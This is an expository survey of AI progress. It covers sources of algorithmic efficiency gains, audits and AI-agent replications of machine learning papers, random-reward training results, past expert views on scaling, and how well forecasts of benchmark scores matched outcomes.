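*Algorithmic progress in language models* implies that better methods made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the methods responsible by removing improvements from small models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements made less than a twofold difference. Together, the improvements they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would give a factor of 21.7, so some of the benefits overlapped. Even with published estimates for improvements they did not test, the total efficiency gain for small models was less than 100-fold.

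Gundlach and colleagues suggest that most of the missing gain appears only at larger scale. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computing as Transformers to reach one level of loss, but 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to a 2023 computing budget gives

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

where 352 is the gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, 3.7 is the gain from Chinchilla's balance of model size and data, and 2.6 covers everything else they included. Because the gains multiply, the researchers compared them on a logarithmic scale, on which the first two account for 88% of the total.

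The figure of 352 is uncertain. The experiments used networks with fewer than 30 million parameters, so the estimate extrapolates far beyond the sizes tested, and LSTMs might have done better if researchers had spent as many years learning to scale them. The total also falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. But the direction is plausible, and it implies that small tests can miss the most valuable ideas as well as favor ones that help less at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might even hurt small models but help large ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies similar reasoning to automated AI research, where much better algorithms might bring little benefit until developers have enough computing power to use them.

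### Which ideas get compared

The share of ideas that succeed depends heavily on the threshold for success, so anyone forecasting whether a change will "work" needs to know which threshold applies. In Zhao and colleagues' tests at 1.2 billion parameters, 12 of the 19 changes (63%) scored above the standard model, six (32%) did so by more than two standard deviations, and two (11%) passed the strict test.

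These percentages cover only changes with a published test on a model with at least 500 million parameters, so they don't apply to research ideas in general. Tay and colleagues also chose some of their designs because those designs had done well in the 2021 study. Ideas that failed in their inventors' first trials rarely reach a test at this scale, so the success rate among everything researchers try is probably lower.

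The choice of baseline, by contrast, lowers the measured success rate. Zhao and colleagues' standard model already included a gated activation function, one of the clearest successes of 2021, so it could not count as a success in 2026. As the best ideas become part of the standard design, the remaining ones have to improve on a stronger baseline, which may partly explain a low success rate.

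## Published results that failed when re-run

When Narang and colleagues re-implemented dozens of published changes to the Transformer, most of the improvements disappeared, though the originally reported numbers could all have been accurate. Whether a result "fails" depends on what the people re-running it were testing.

Researchers can re-run the original code to see whether it produces the published number. They can also write new code from the paper's description, which tests whether the description is complete. *From Reproduction to Replication* calls the first approach reproduction and the second replication. Researchers can also test the claim itself, using a different model or a properly tuned baseline. A re-run may reproduce a new method's score exactly even though the method only looked better than older ones because its inventors barely tuned the older ones. Some checks, such as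 the corrected fit of the Chinchilla formula, need no new training.

### Audits up to 2023

Several groups have re-tested many papers from one area at once. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven versions of generative adversarial networks, which create images by training one network to fool another. Two versions came from the original 2014 paper and five from later work. With enough tuning and repeated training runs, most reached similar scores, and none consistently beat the better-known of the 2014 versions. The later papers' gains may have come mainly from extra tuning and computing power.

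Henderson and colleagues (2018) examined four reinforcement learning algorithms on simulated robots. In one test, they trained the same algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines a run's random choices. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' averages differed so much that they seemed to come from two different algorithms. There are 126 ways to split ten runs like this, so the example shows that five runs can mislead but not how often they do. Many papers at the time reported five runs or fewer.

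Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 neural networks for recommending products or films, all presented at leading conferences, and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Six of those often did worse than simple methods, such as recommending whatever people with similar tastes had liked, and the seventh did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019), in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, extended the study and found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible networks.

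Musgrave and colleagues (2020) re-tested published methods in metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together. They compared 13 loss functions, plus one variant, on three image collections. Earlier papers had reported large gains over two older methods, but the gains were marginal when every method used the same network and tuning procedure. In some of those papers, the new method had used a newer network than the baselines, and in many, researchers had chosen their settings by looking at the test results.

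Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected 294 papers from 17 fields that were affected by data leakage, in which information about the test data gets into the training. Many of these papers used methods other than deep learning. In their case study of civil war prediction, every paper that claimed complex models beat logistic regression, a much simpler method, contained leakage. When they corrected the leakage, the advantage vanished.

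In a broader 2019 study, Edward Raff reported that he had tried to re-implement 255 machine learning papers without using the authors' code and had succeeded with 162.

### Random rewards that improved a model's mathematics

After DeepSeek's success with outcome rewards, researchers tried ever weaker training signals, often on Alibaba's Qwen models. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with DeepSeek's algorithm but replaced the usual reward with worse ones. One gave each answer a 50% chance of a reward regardless of its content. The table shows the results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems on which the model had scored 49.4% before training.

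| What earned the reward | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The researchers then trained eight more models in the same way. General-purpose Qwen models clearly improved with every reward except the random one. Llama models from Meta and OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI mostly stayed level or got worse unless the rewards were informative. Shao and colleagues also re-tested two methods published by other groups, one that rewards a model's most common answer and one that trains on a single problem. The published scores were real, but while both methods worked on Qwen models, they failed on other families with few exceptions.

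Shao and colleagues proposed that training brings out a habit the model already had. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. After training on false rewards, about 90% of answers contained code. If accuracy within each style had stayed the same, switching entirely to code would have raised the score by 11.5 points. The change of style alone therefore explains only about half of the 21.4-point gain from coin-flip rewards.

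It is also unclear why a coin flip would favor code. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attributed this to clipping, the rule that limits how far an update can change a probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024 before the rule stops it. A token with a probability of 0.9 never reaches its upper limit of 1.08, because probabilities can't exceed 1, but the rule still stops it from falling below 0.72. Random pushes up and down don't cancel, so the model becomes more likely to write what it already tended to write.

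*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposes instead that the model had memorized the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable, and reversed rewards quickly ruined performance. Qwen2.5-Math's developers had acknowledged possible overlap with the test data, according to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025).

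Shao and colleagues' results also point to memorization. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME. On the 2025 exam, which appeared after the model was built, none of the weak or false rewards added more than 4.5 points, or little more than one problem out of 30. Memorization alone doesn't explain why random rewards would bring out the answers, but clipping might, since it favors likely outputs and memorized answers are already likely.

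*Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a third view, that clipping has too small an effect to matter and that strong models of any family can benefit from random rewards. It leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that random rewards also affected OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and attributes the effects to dormant abilities. Part of the original gain may also come from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the baselines in several such papers, including the original, and argue that training should at least beat a better prompt, which requires no training.

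### Results that held up better than their explanations

The Singapore company Sapient's *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced a small, brain-inspired network of 27 million parameters, in which one module plans slowly and another works out details quickly. The network scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples.

*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, re-ran HRM on 100 hidden puzzles and it scored 32%, lower than on the public puzzles. Some of the drop could be chance, and the hidden puzzles may be harder. A model that had merely overfitted the public puzzles could have fallen to 10% or less, so ARC Prize considered the published result approximately confirmed.

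The two modules, however, contributed little. When ARC Prize trained an ordinary Transformer of the same size with the same process, without any tuning, it scored within about five points of the original model. Most of the benefit came from an outer loop, barely discussed in the original paper, that feeds the model's answer back in for revision. Allowing one revision raised the score by 13 points, and allowing seven doubled the score. The model had also learned little that carried over between tasks. It still scored 31% when trained only on the example pairs from the puzzles it would be tested on.

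*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) cites two later studies that agree about the modules. One, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, replaced the modules with a single, even smaller network and won first place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards. Under the original explanation, that simplification should have hurt performance.

Batch normalization had a similar history on a much larger scale. Ioffe and Szegedy introduced it in 2015, and it soon became standard in image networks. It rescales each unit's values across a small batch of examples so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For example, 2, 4, 6 and 8 become about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network can then learn a new scale and offset. Ioffe and Szegedy said the method worked by stabilizing each layer's inputs, which otherwise shift as earlier layers change during training.

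In 2018, Santurkar and colleagues tested the explanation that batch normalization helps by reducing shifts in each layer's inputs during training. After the normalization, they added random noise whose mean and spread changed at every step, which made the inputs shift more than in a network without batch normalization. The noisy network trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalization and better than one with none, although the explanation implied that it should train slowly. Santurkar and colleagues argued that the method helps by making the loss change more smoothly as the parameters change, so larger adjustments are safe. Practitioners kept using batch normalization.

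### Re-running whole conferences with AI agents

People can now use AI agents to check hundreds of papers. Hugging Face (2026), a company that hosts AI models and data, ran a public challenge from July 15 to August 2, 2026, in which people used coding agents to test papers accepted to ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers. They verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every claim in 266 (12%). In 23% of the papers, at least one claim was falsified or contested.

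An automated judge decided each case. Under Hugging Face's rules, a full reproduction or a full falsification earned two points and a small-scale reproduction earned one. Participants could replace an expensive commercial model with a similar open one and still get full credit, unless the research was about that model.

SAI, an organization co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, took the 168 ICML papers picked for talks, the top 0.7% of submissions, and completed re-runs of 105. According to *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, SAI reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in only eight. The most common problems included missing files, broken software and code whose output did not match the paper. In one case, the authors advertised training only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the version they released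 had trained 6.31%. SAI put the median cost of a full re-run at about $8,900, and 17 papers would have cost over $100,000 each.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) set a narrower test using 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another leading conference. For each paper, it fixed in advance one published number to reproduce and how close a new result had to be to count as a success. The number came from the least resource-intensive experiment that still supported the paper's main claim, and an AI agent had to reproduce it by running the experiment itself. The best of four agents succeeded on 14 of 34 papers with released code, data and trained models. The best result was 9 of 33 when the agent had to train the model, and 5 of 33 when it had to write the code. None of the four agents was a Claude, GPT or Gemini model.

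Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, used an AI agent to inspect code without fully re-running the experiments. Of 100 randomly chosen papers, 87 had released code, and the agent found 609 discrepancies in them. Researchers checked 120 of these findings and judged 1.7% to be incorrect.

### What the failure rates measure

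The audits' success rates run from 8% to 64%.

| Audit | Sample | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raff | 255 papers | Re-implemented without the authors' code | 64% |
| Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues | 18 recommender networks | Reproduced with reasonable effort | 39% |
| Abid | 2,226 papers | At least one claim verified | 51% |
| Abid | 2,226 papers | Every claim verified | 12% |
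| SAI | 105 papers | Over 40% of claims reproduced | 32% |
| SAI | 105 papers | Over 80% of claims reproduced | 8% |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | 34 papers with code, data and models | One number matched | 41% |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | 33 papers without code | One number matched | 15% |

Much of this variation comes from how success is defined. The same ICML challenge has a success rate of 51% if only one claim must hold, but 12% if all of them must.

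The samples are not typical of the field. Researchers tend to audit areas where they already suspect a problem, such as recommender systems. Kapoor and Narayanan gathered only papers in which someone had already found leakage, so their 294 cases can't be used to calculate how common leakage is. SAI could complete re-runs only where it had enough to work with, and participants in the ICML challenge chose which papers to re-run.

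Many failures are also the fault of whoever did the re-run. Raff emailed questions about 50 papers to their authors. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied and only one of the other 24, which suggests he often lacked a detail the authors could have supplied. Salunkhe and colleagues' agents typically stopped failed attempts after using 29% of their computing budget, and in 63 of 400 runs they wrote the method themselves without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Another 76 runs followed the method faithfully but missed the target, and the researchers could not separate agent error from differences in hardware or random seed. When SAI left out experiments that had not run, had stopped early or had needed too much hardware, the median share of claims it reproduced rose from under 30% to between 42% and 50%.

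A better agent would therefore raise the success rate without any change in the papers. Researchers have begun to train agents for this work. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes one called Faraday, which uses GPT-5.5 as a coding tool. It also describes 310 tasks that involve reproducing figures from 100 papers.

Reported falsifications may also be wrong. Reviewers of the ICML challenge overturned some, and different teams reported conflicting results for 242 papers. A commenter replying to ProCreations, who came second, described one such conflict over a mathematical claim about a range of values. Another participant had tested mostly inside the range and accepted the claim, but ProCreations had run the better experiment, testing the end of the range and finding the claim false there.

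Other errors probably go unrecorded. *Position* (2025) argues that conferences need a track for refutations and describes prize-winning papers that other researchers publicly contested. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026), now an official part of NeurIPS, accepted 16 papers this year.

The failure rate may also be changing. *The embrace of open science* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) examined 56,800 papers from five AI conferences and estimated that the reproducible share rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. This estimate was based on whether authors had shared code and data, without re-running anything. Iversen and colleagues sampled papers at random instead of choosing suspect areas, but their study doesn't give a failure rate either. They found code for every result they traced in only 8% of papers, and a result whose code is missing may still be correct.

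## What experts said about scaling before the results came in

Researchers argued about scaling for years before the largest models existed, and many of them put their opinions in writing. They often ran three claims together:

1. A model's loss would keep falling as developers added parameters, data and computing power.
2. Useful new abilities would come with the lower loss.
3. Scaling alone would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), i.e., AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.

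Someone can accept that loss will fall and still doubt that useful new abilities will follow. So far, results have contradicted people who expected loss to stop falling, and have mostly contradicted those who expected no useful new abilities. Whether scaling alone can produce AGI is still an open question.

### Doubts up to 2018

Ilya Sutskever, who helped build the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, said that before then people "didn't believe large neural networks could be trained" (quoted in Gwern Branwen, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, 2020). The win quickly changed attitudes. Marcus (2018) recalls in *Deep Learning* that deep learning was on the front page of The New York Times by the end of the year.

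Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, accepted that deep learning worked but argued in The New Yorker in 2012 that it was only part of what intelligent machines would need. He wrote that it had no obvious way to make logical inferences and would struggle with abstract ideas such as "sibling". In 2018 he raised ten concerns about deep learning and wrote that it "may well be approaching a wall".

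Marcus traced many of these concerns to one weakness, that networks handle examples similar to their training data but fail on others. In 1997 he had trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers. They could copy some new even numbers, but when given 15 (1111 in binary) they returned 14 (1110). Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so training had never taught them to output a final 1. Adding more units and layers did not help.

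That is a reasonable argument that scaling alone would not reach AGI, but a weaker one that progress would soon stop, because developers can also broaden the training data so that fewer questions fall outside it.

Other prominent researchers had doubts. François Chollet, then at Google, wrote in December 2017 that vision and speech had entered "diminishing returns territory". Geoffrey Hinton said he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust each weight during training, because he worried about its dependence on labeled data. Language models use backpropagation but avoid that problem because their training text needs no labels.

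### The case for scale

Sutskever thought the ideas behind deep learning had long existed, but that researchers had lacked data, computing power and the conviction that the ideas would work. Even at OpenAI, which he co-founded, people were unsure how long the gains would last. Greg Brockman said of the company's game-playing program, "We kept waiting to hit a wall".

Branwen gave a fuller argument in response to GPT-3. A text-prediction model first learns which letters are common, then words, then grammar. Once it has learned these easy patterns, it can improve only by learning harder things, such as facts and reasoning, which barely affect the loss. Suppose a sentence of 72 characters says that Janelle ate ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that picks "he" or "she" at random has a loss of one bit on that word, or about 0.014 bits per character over the sentence, yet any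 reader would notice the wrong pronoun. A small fall in loss could therefore reflect a large gain in ability.

Branwen used the term "strong scaling hypothesis" for the idea that ever larger networks would develop ever more sophisticated behavior. Under the weak version, which Branwen attributed to DeepMind, researchers would still have to invent the right algorithms piece by piece and then scale up each one.

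Branwen had not been certain either. The argument had felt like a magic trick, because it did not show that a model could reach a low enough loss with the text and computing power available. Branwen had also expected the gains to start tailing off by about 100 billion parameters, and was surprised when GPT-3, with 175 billion, stayed on the curve. Branwen extrapolated that a model with a thousand times GPT-3's computing power would have a loss of 1.24 bits, down from GPT-3's 1.73, but did not know what it would be able to do. Nor did Branwen know of anyone who had predicted GPT-3's abilities quantitatively.

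Branwen's essay also wrongly called it unlikely that GPT-3 would start an arms race. Within two years, DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia had all helped to build larger models.

### Doubts after GPT-3

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen recalls that most people at first found the GPT-3 paper disappointing because such a large model had raised benchmark scores only moderately.

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) defined meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. They argued that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning because it never has access to the speaker's intentions. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the people chatting over it. In their view, the octopus could manage small talk but could not help if the other person was being attacked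 by a bear and asked how to make a weapon out of sticks.

The main argument of "Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) does not concern loss, and no test score could refute it, because it depends on how the paper defines meaning. But the paper's story of an octopus that learns language by listening to two people's conversations does suggest that language models' practical abilities would be limited. The story was a misleading guide to later models, partly because they learned from far more varied text than the octopus hears.

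In one of the clearest predictions about abilities, the forum post *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021) said that people would make wonderful new things with larger models, but that the models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not. It said they would get better at producing text that looked like abstract reasoning, but that little would come of it. Gold medals at the mathematical olympiad four years later are strong evidence against that last prediction, although they came from reinforcement learning as well as scale.

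Marcus returned to the subject in March 2022 with *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay in the magazine Nautilus. He made three main points about scaling:

- Predicting words is not the same as understanding, so a falling loss does not show that a model understands more.
- Scaling laws are observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had.
- Larger models had begun to falter on measures such as truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

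Gary Marcus's 2022 warning that scaling laws might not hold indefinitely was fair, but loss has continued to fall. His examples of poor reasoning included GPT-3's claim that a person would die after drinking cranberry juice mixed with a teaspoon of grape juice. These examples became outdated a year later, when GPT-4 came out and was much better at reasoning.

### The 2022 survey of language researchers

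Individual critics and enthusiasts may not represent their field. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the use of computers to handle human language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They advertised on the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) mailing list, on Twitter and Slack, and with flyers and stickers at a conference in Dublin. They also emailed 568 senior authors and gave $10 to charity for each response.

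The survey was completed by 480 people. The published results cover only the 327 who had co-authored at least two ACL papers in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who met that condition. The sample was skewed toward academics (73%) and people in the United States (58%, compared with 35% of ACL members).

The statement on scaling was that, given whatever computing power and data could exist this century, "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" would be enough to practically solve "any important real-world problem or application in NLP". Respondents could agree or disagree, strongly or weakly. There was no neutral option, but they could decline to take a side, and the percentages leave those answers out. They then guessed how many of their colleagues would agree.

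| Statement | Agreed (%) | Average guess (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling existing techniques will be enough | 17 | 47 |
| Some text-only model could understand language | 51 | 49 |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72 | 58 |
| The field should use more insights from related sciences | 82 | 53 |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88 | 65 |

The gap between the guesses and the true figures was larger on scaling than on any other question in the survey. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion had made belief in scaling look more common than it was. But people who are unsure also tend to guess near 50%. The guesses in the table span only 18 points, while the true figures span 71, so uncertainty probably explains much of the gap.

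Half of the respondents, including 65% of women and 42% of men, agreed that explicit representations based on linguistic theory, such as diagrams of a sentence's grammar, would be necessary for some important problems. Since 83% rejected the statement on scaling, about a third or more must have doubted scaling without thinking that linguistic structure was necessary.

The statement covers every important problem and the whole century, so the 83% could reject it and still expect larger models to become very useful. Rejecting it therefore doesn't show that they were wrong about what happened next. Among all respondents, 57% agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps toward AGI.

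### From the 2024 slowdown to 2026

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. That month Sutskever, who had long argued for scale, told Reuters that gains from scaling up pretraining had leveled off.

OpenAI's own loss record confirms the reported slowdown, but its models kept improving through reinforcement learning. Doubters had expected loss to fall without bringing useful abilities, but for a while models gained useful abilities even though loss was falling slowly. Loss fell faster in 2026, so the slowdown was not a permanent limit.

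AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field, published in March 2025. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. Academics made up 67% of the respondents, and 19% worked for companies. The result doesn't show whether opinion had changed since the 2022 survey, because the two surveys asked different people different questions. It also doesn't show whether respondents expected loss to keep falling or new abilities to appear.

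In 2026 the disagreement is mostly about AGI. Sutton, for example, expects a different kind of system to overtake language models. Developers now combine pretraining with so much reinforcement learning that, even if they reach AGI, people may disagree about whether scaling alone was responsible.

### What remains of the case on reliability

One of Marcus's ten concerns in 2018, that people often could not fully trust a network's answers, has held up better than his suggestion that deep learning might be hitting a wall. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. On a stricter measure, which required four correct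 answers to each of the four variants, the same five averaged 85.8%.

Errors are concentrated in certain questions, so a model gets 16 answers in a row right more often than the 61% of the time expected if each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right 97.8% of the time on one try and got all four tries right 97.5% of the time. It therefore nearly always failed on the same few questions, and asking it again would seldom help.

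Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and longer reasoning did little to fix them. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, its strict score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3.1 on vision. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or missed a changed detail in a puzzle and solved the well-known version instead. Marcus's argument about training data would lead one to expect such mistakes.

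The test probably overstates how often models fail at everyday tasks, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had gotten wrong while they were writing the test. People working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one try, below the best models' scores, and nobody tested people on repeated tries, so the results don't show that the best models are less reliable than people. They do show that the models still fail at things most people find trivial. The gap is shrinking, though, with Claude Fable 5.2 scoring 73.7% on the strict measure, up from 49.7% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

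### Why these opinions are hard to score

Many of the statements were too vague to be proved wrong. Nine of Marcus's ten headings in 2018 contain the words "thus far", so they describe the systems of the time and make no predictions about later ones. He also warned of a wall but didn't say when deep learning would reach it.

Critics and enthusiasts also judge each other's statements against different outcomes. In 2016 Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them. Marcus replied in 2022 that not one radiologist had been replaced. That was true, but it doesn't show whether deep learning or radiologists were better at reading scans. Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that his 2022 essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. The essay was about that, but it also suggested that deep learning might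 "already be running into scaling limits", and a reader on Marcus's Substack cited GPT-4 as evidence against its title.

Selective quotation can make the same person look like a doubter or a believer. Hinton was suspicious of backpropagation in 2017, but in 2020 he said that deep learning would "be able to do everything". Headlines can also narrow a finding. The AAAI survey asked about current approaches in general, but The Decoder reported its results under the title *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Branwen's essay is dated May 28, 2020, but the online version includes material from later years, so readers can't assume that every sentence in it came before the results it discusses.

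A few of the opinions were predictions with dates. In the 2022 survey, 61% of respondents thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited language systems in 2030 would be clearly inspired by recent linguistics or cognitive science, and 30% expected funding and jobs in the field to fall by at least half from their peak by 2032.

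## Forecasts of AI progress scored against outcomes

Few people who argued about scaling made forecasts that specified a measurement, a date and a probability. Since 2021, several groups have asked forecasters for all three. Most of the questions are about the best score anyone will have reached on a benchmark by a given date.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Its forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks as of June 30 of every year from 2022 to 2025.

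| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (actions in videos) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to cause mistakes) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The largest miss was on MATH, where the best score in 2021 was 6.9%. The forecast for June 30, 2022 was 12.7%. On that day, Google announced Minerva, a language model with extra training in mathematics, which scored 50.3%. The size of the miss depended on the deadline, since the record had been about 7% the day before and the forecast would have been slightly too high. Steinhardt had been surprised that the forecasters expected more than 50% by 2025, and Minerva reached that score three years early.

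Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter, so some forecasts looked more confident than the forecasters were, but that can't be the whole explanation. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to predict the 2026 MATH score using software without this limit. Minerva's result was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, so the group had given only about a 25% chance that models would do better by 2026 than Minerva did in 2022.

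In July 2022 Steinhardt published personal forecasts for June 2023. The record on MATH rose to 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did reasonably well on MATH but were again far too low on MMLU. Extrapolating the previous year's gain on MATH would have given a forecast of about 94%.

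The contest's rules also affected the outcome. The 69.6% was the majority-vote score in Lightman and colleagues' study of process rewards. Their best method scored 78.2%, but it didn't count because they had trained it on data that the contest excluded.

### The 2022 tournament

The olympiad forecasts of 8.6% and 2.3% came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters between June and October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

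| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The average surprise was about 2.2 bits for the experts and 3.7 for the superforecasters. Some of the difference probably came from what each group had read. In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. They had not accounted for Minerva, which had already reached 50%, and they raised their forecasts in the final stage.

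Over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the superforecasters must have done better outside AI. Both groups clearly beat a sample of the educated public. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, and perhaps beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat extending the trend.

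The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, such as the number of nuclear powers. Predicting no change works well for such questions but very badly for scores on the MATH benchmark, so the combined result doesn't show that the rules would have beaten people on the AI questions.

### The survey for 2025

In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) collected predictions from 421 people for the website AI Digest between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. Epoch AI later compared the median predictions with the results at the end of 2025. On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the performance of the starting code, and a score of 1 matches that of a human expert's solution.

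| Question | Value shown to forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
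| Americans who call technology the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Forecasters could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the result on each of the five benchmarks, but only 58% did for revenue. The benchmark ranges look well calibrated, but everyone was predicting the same five numbers, and models that do well on one of these benchmarks tend to do well on the others. The survey therefore provides much less evidence than hundreds of independent forecasts would.

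The median FrontierMath forecast of 40% is less impressive than it looks, because it combines two groups that erred in opposite directions. OpenAI announced o3 partway through the survey, with a reported score of about 24%. People who answered before the announcement had a median below that score and roughly 30 points below the final result. The median of those who answered afterwards was about 10 points too high.

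Some of the starting values were also out of date. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, not knowing that a US government institute had measured 45% for o1. The revenue figure included an OpenAI number from August 2024, and the true total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow to 3.4 times the starting value. The same growth from the correct starting value would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for two-fifths of the miss. Forecasters also underestimated growth, since revenue rose to almost five times its level in a year.

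Forecasters also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to "high". Epoch AI counts this as having happened, although in May the organizers had expected to leave the question unresolved because OpenAI had changed its rating system.

### The expert panel and the Millennium Prize problems

The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize, and by 2025 people had solved only one. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30% and another quarter more than 81%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) also gives forecasts of 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030.

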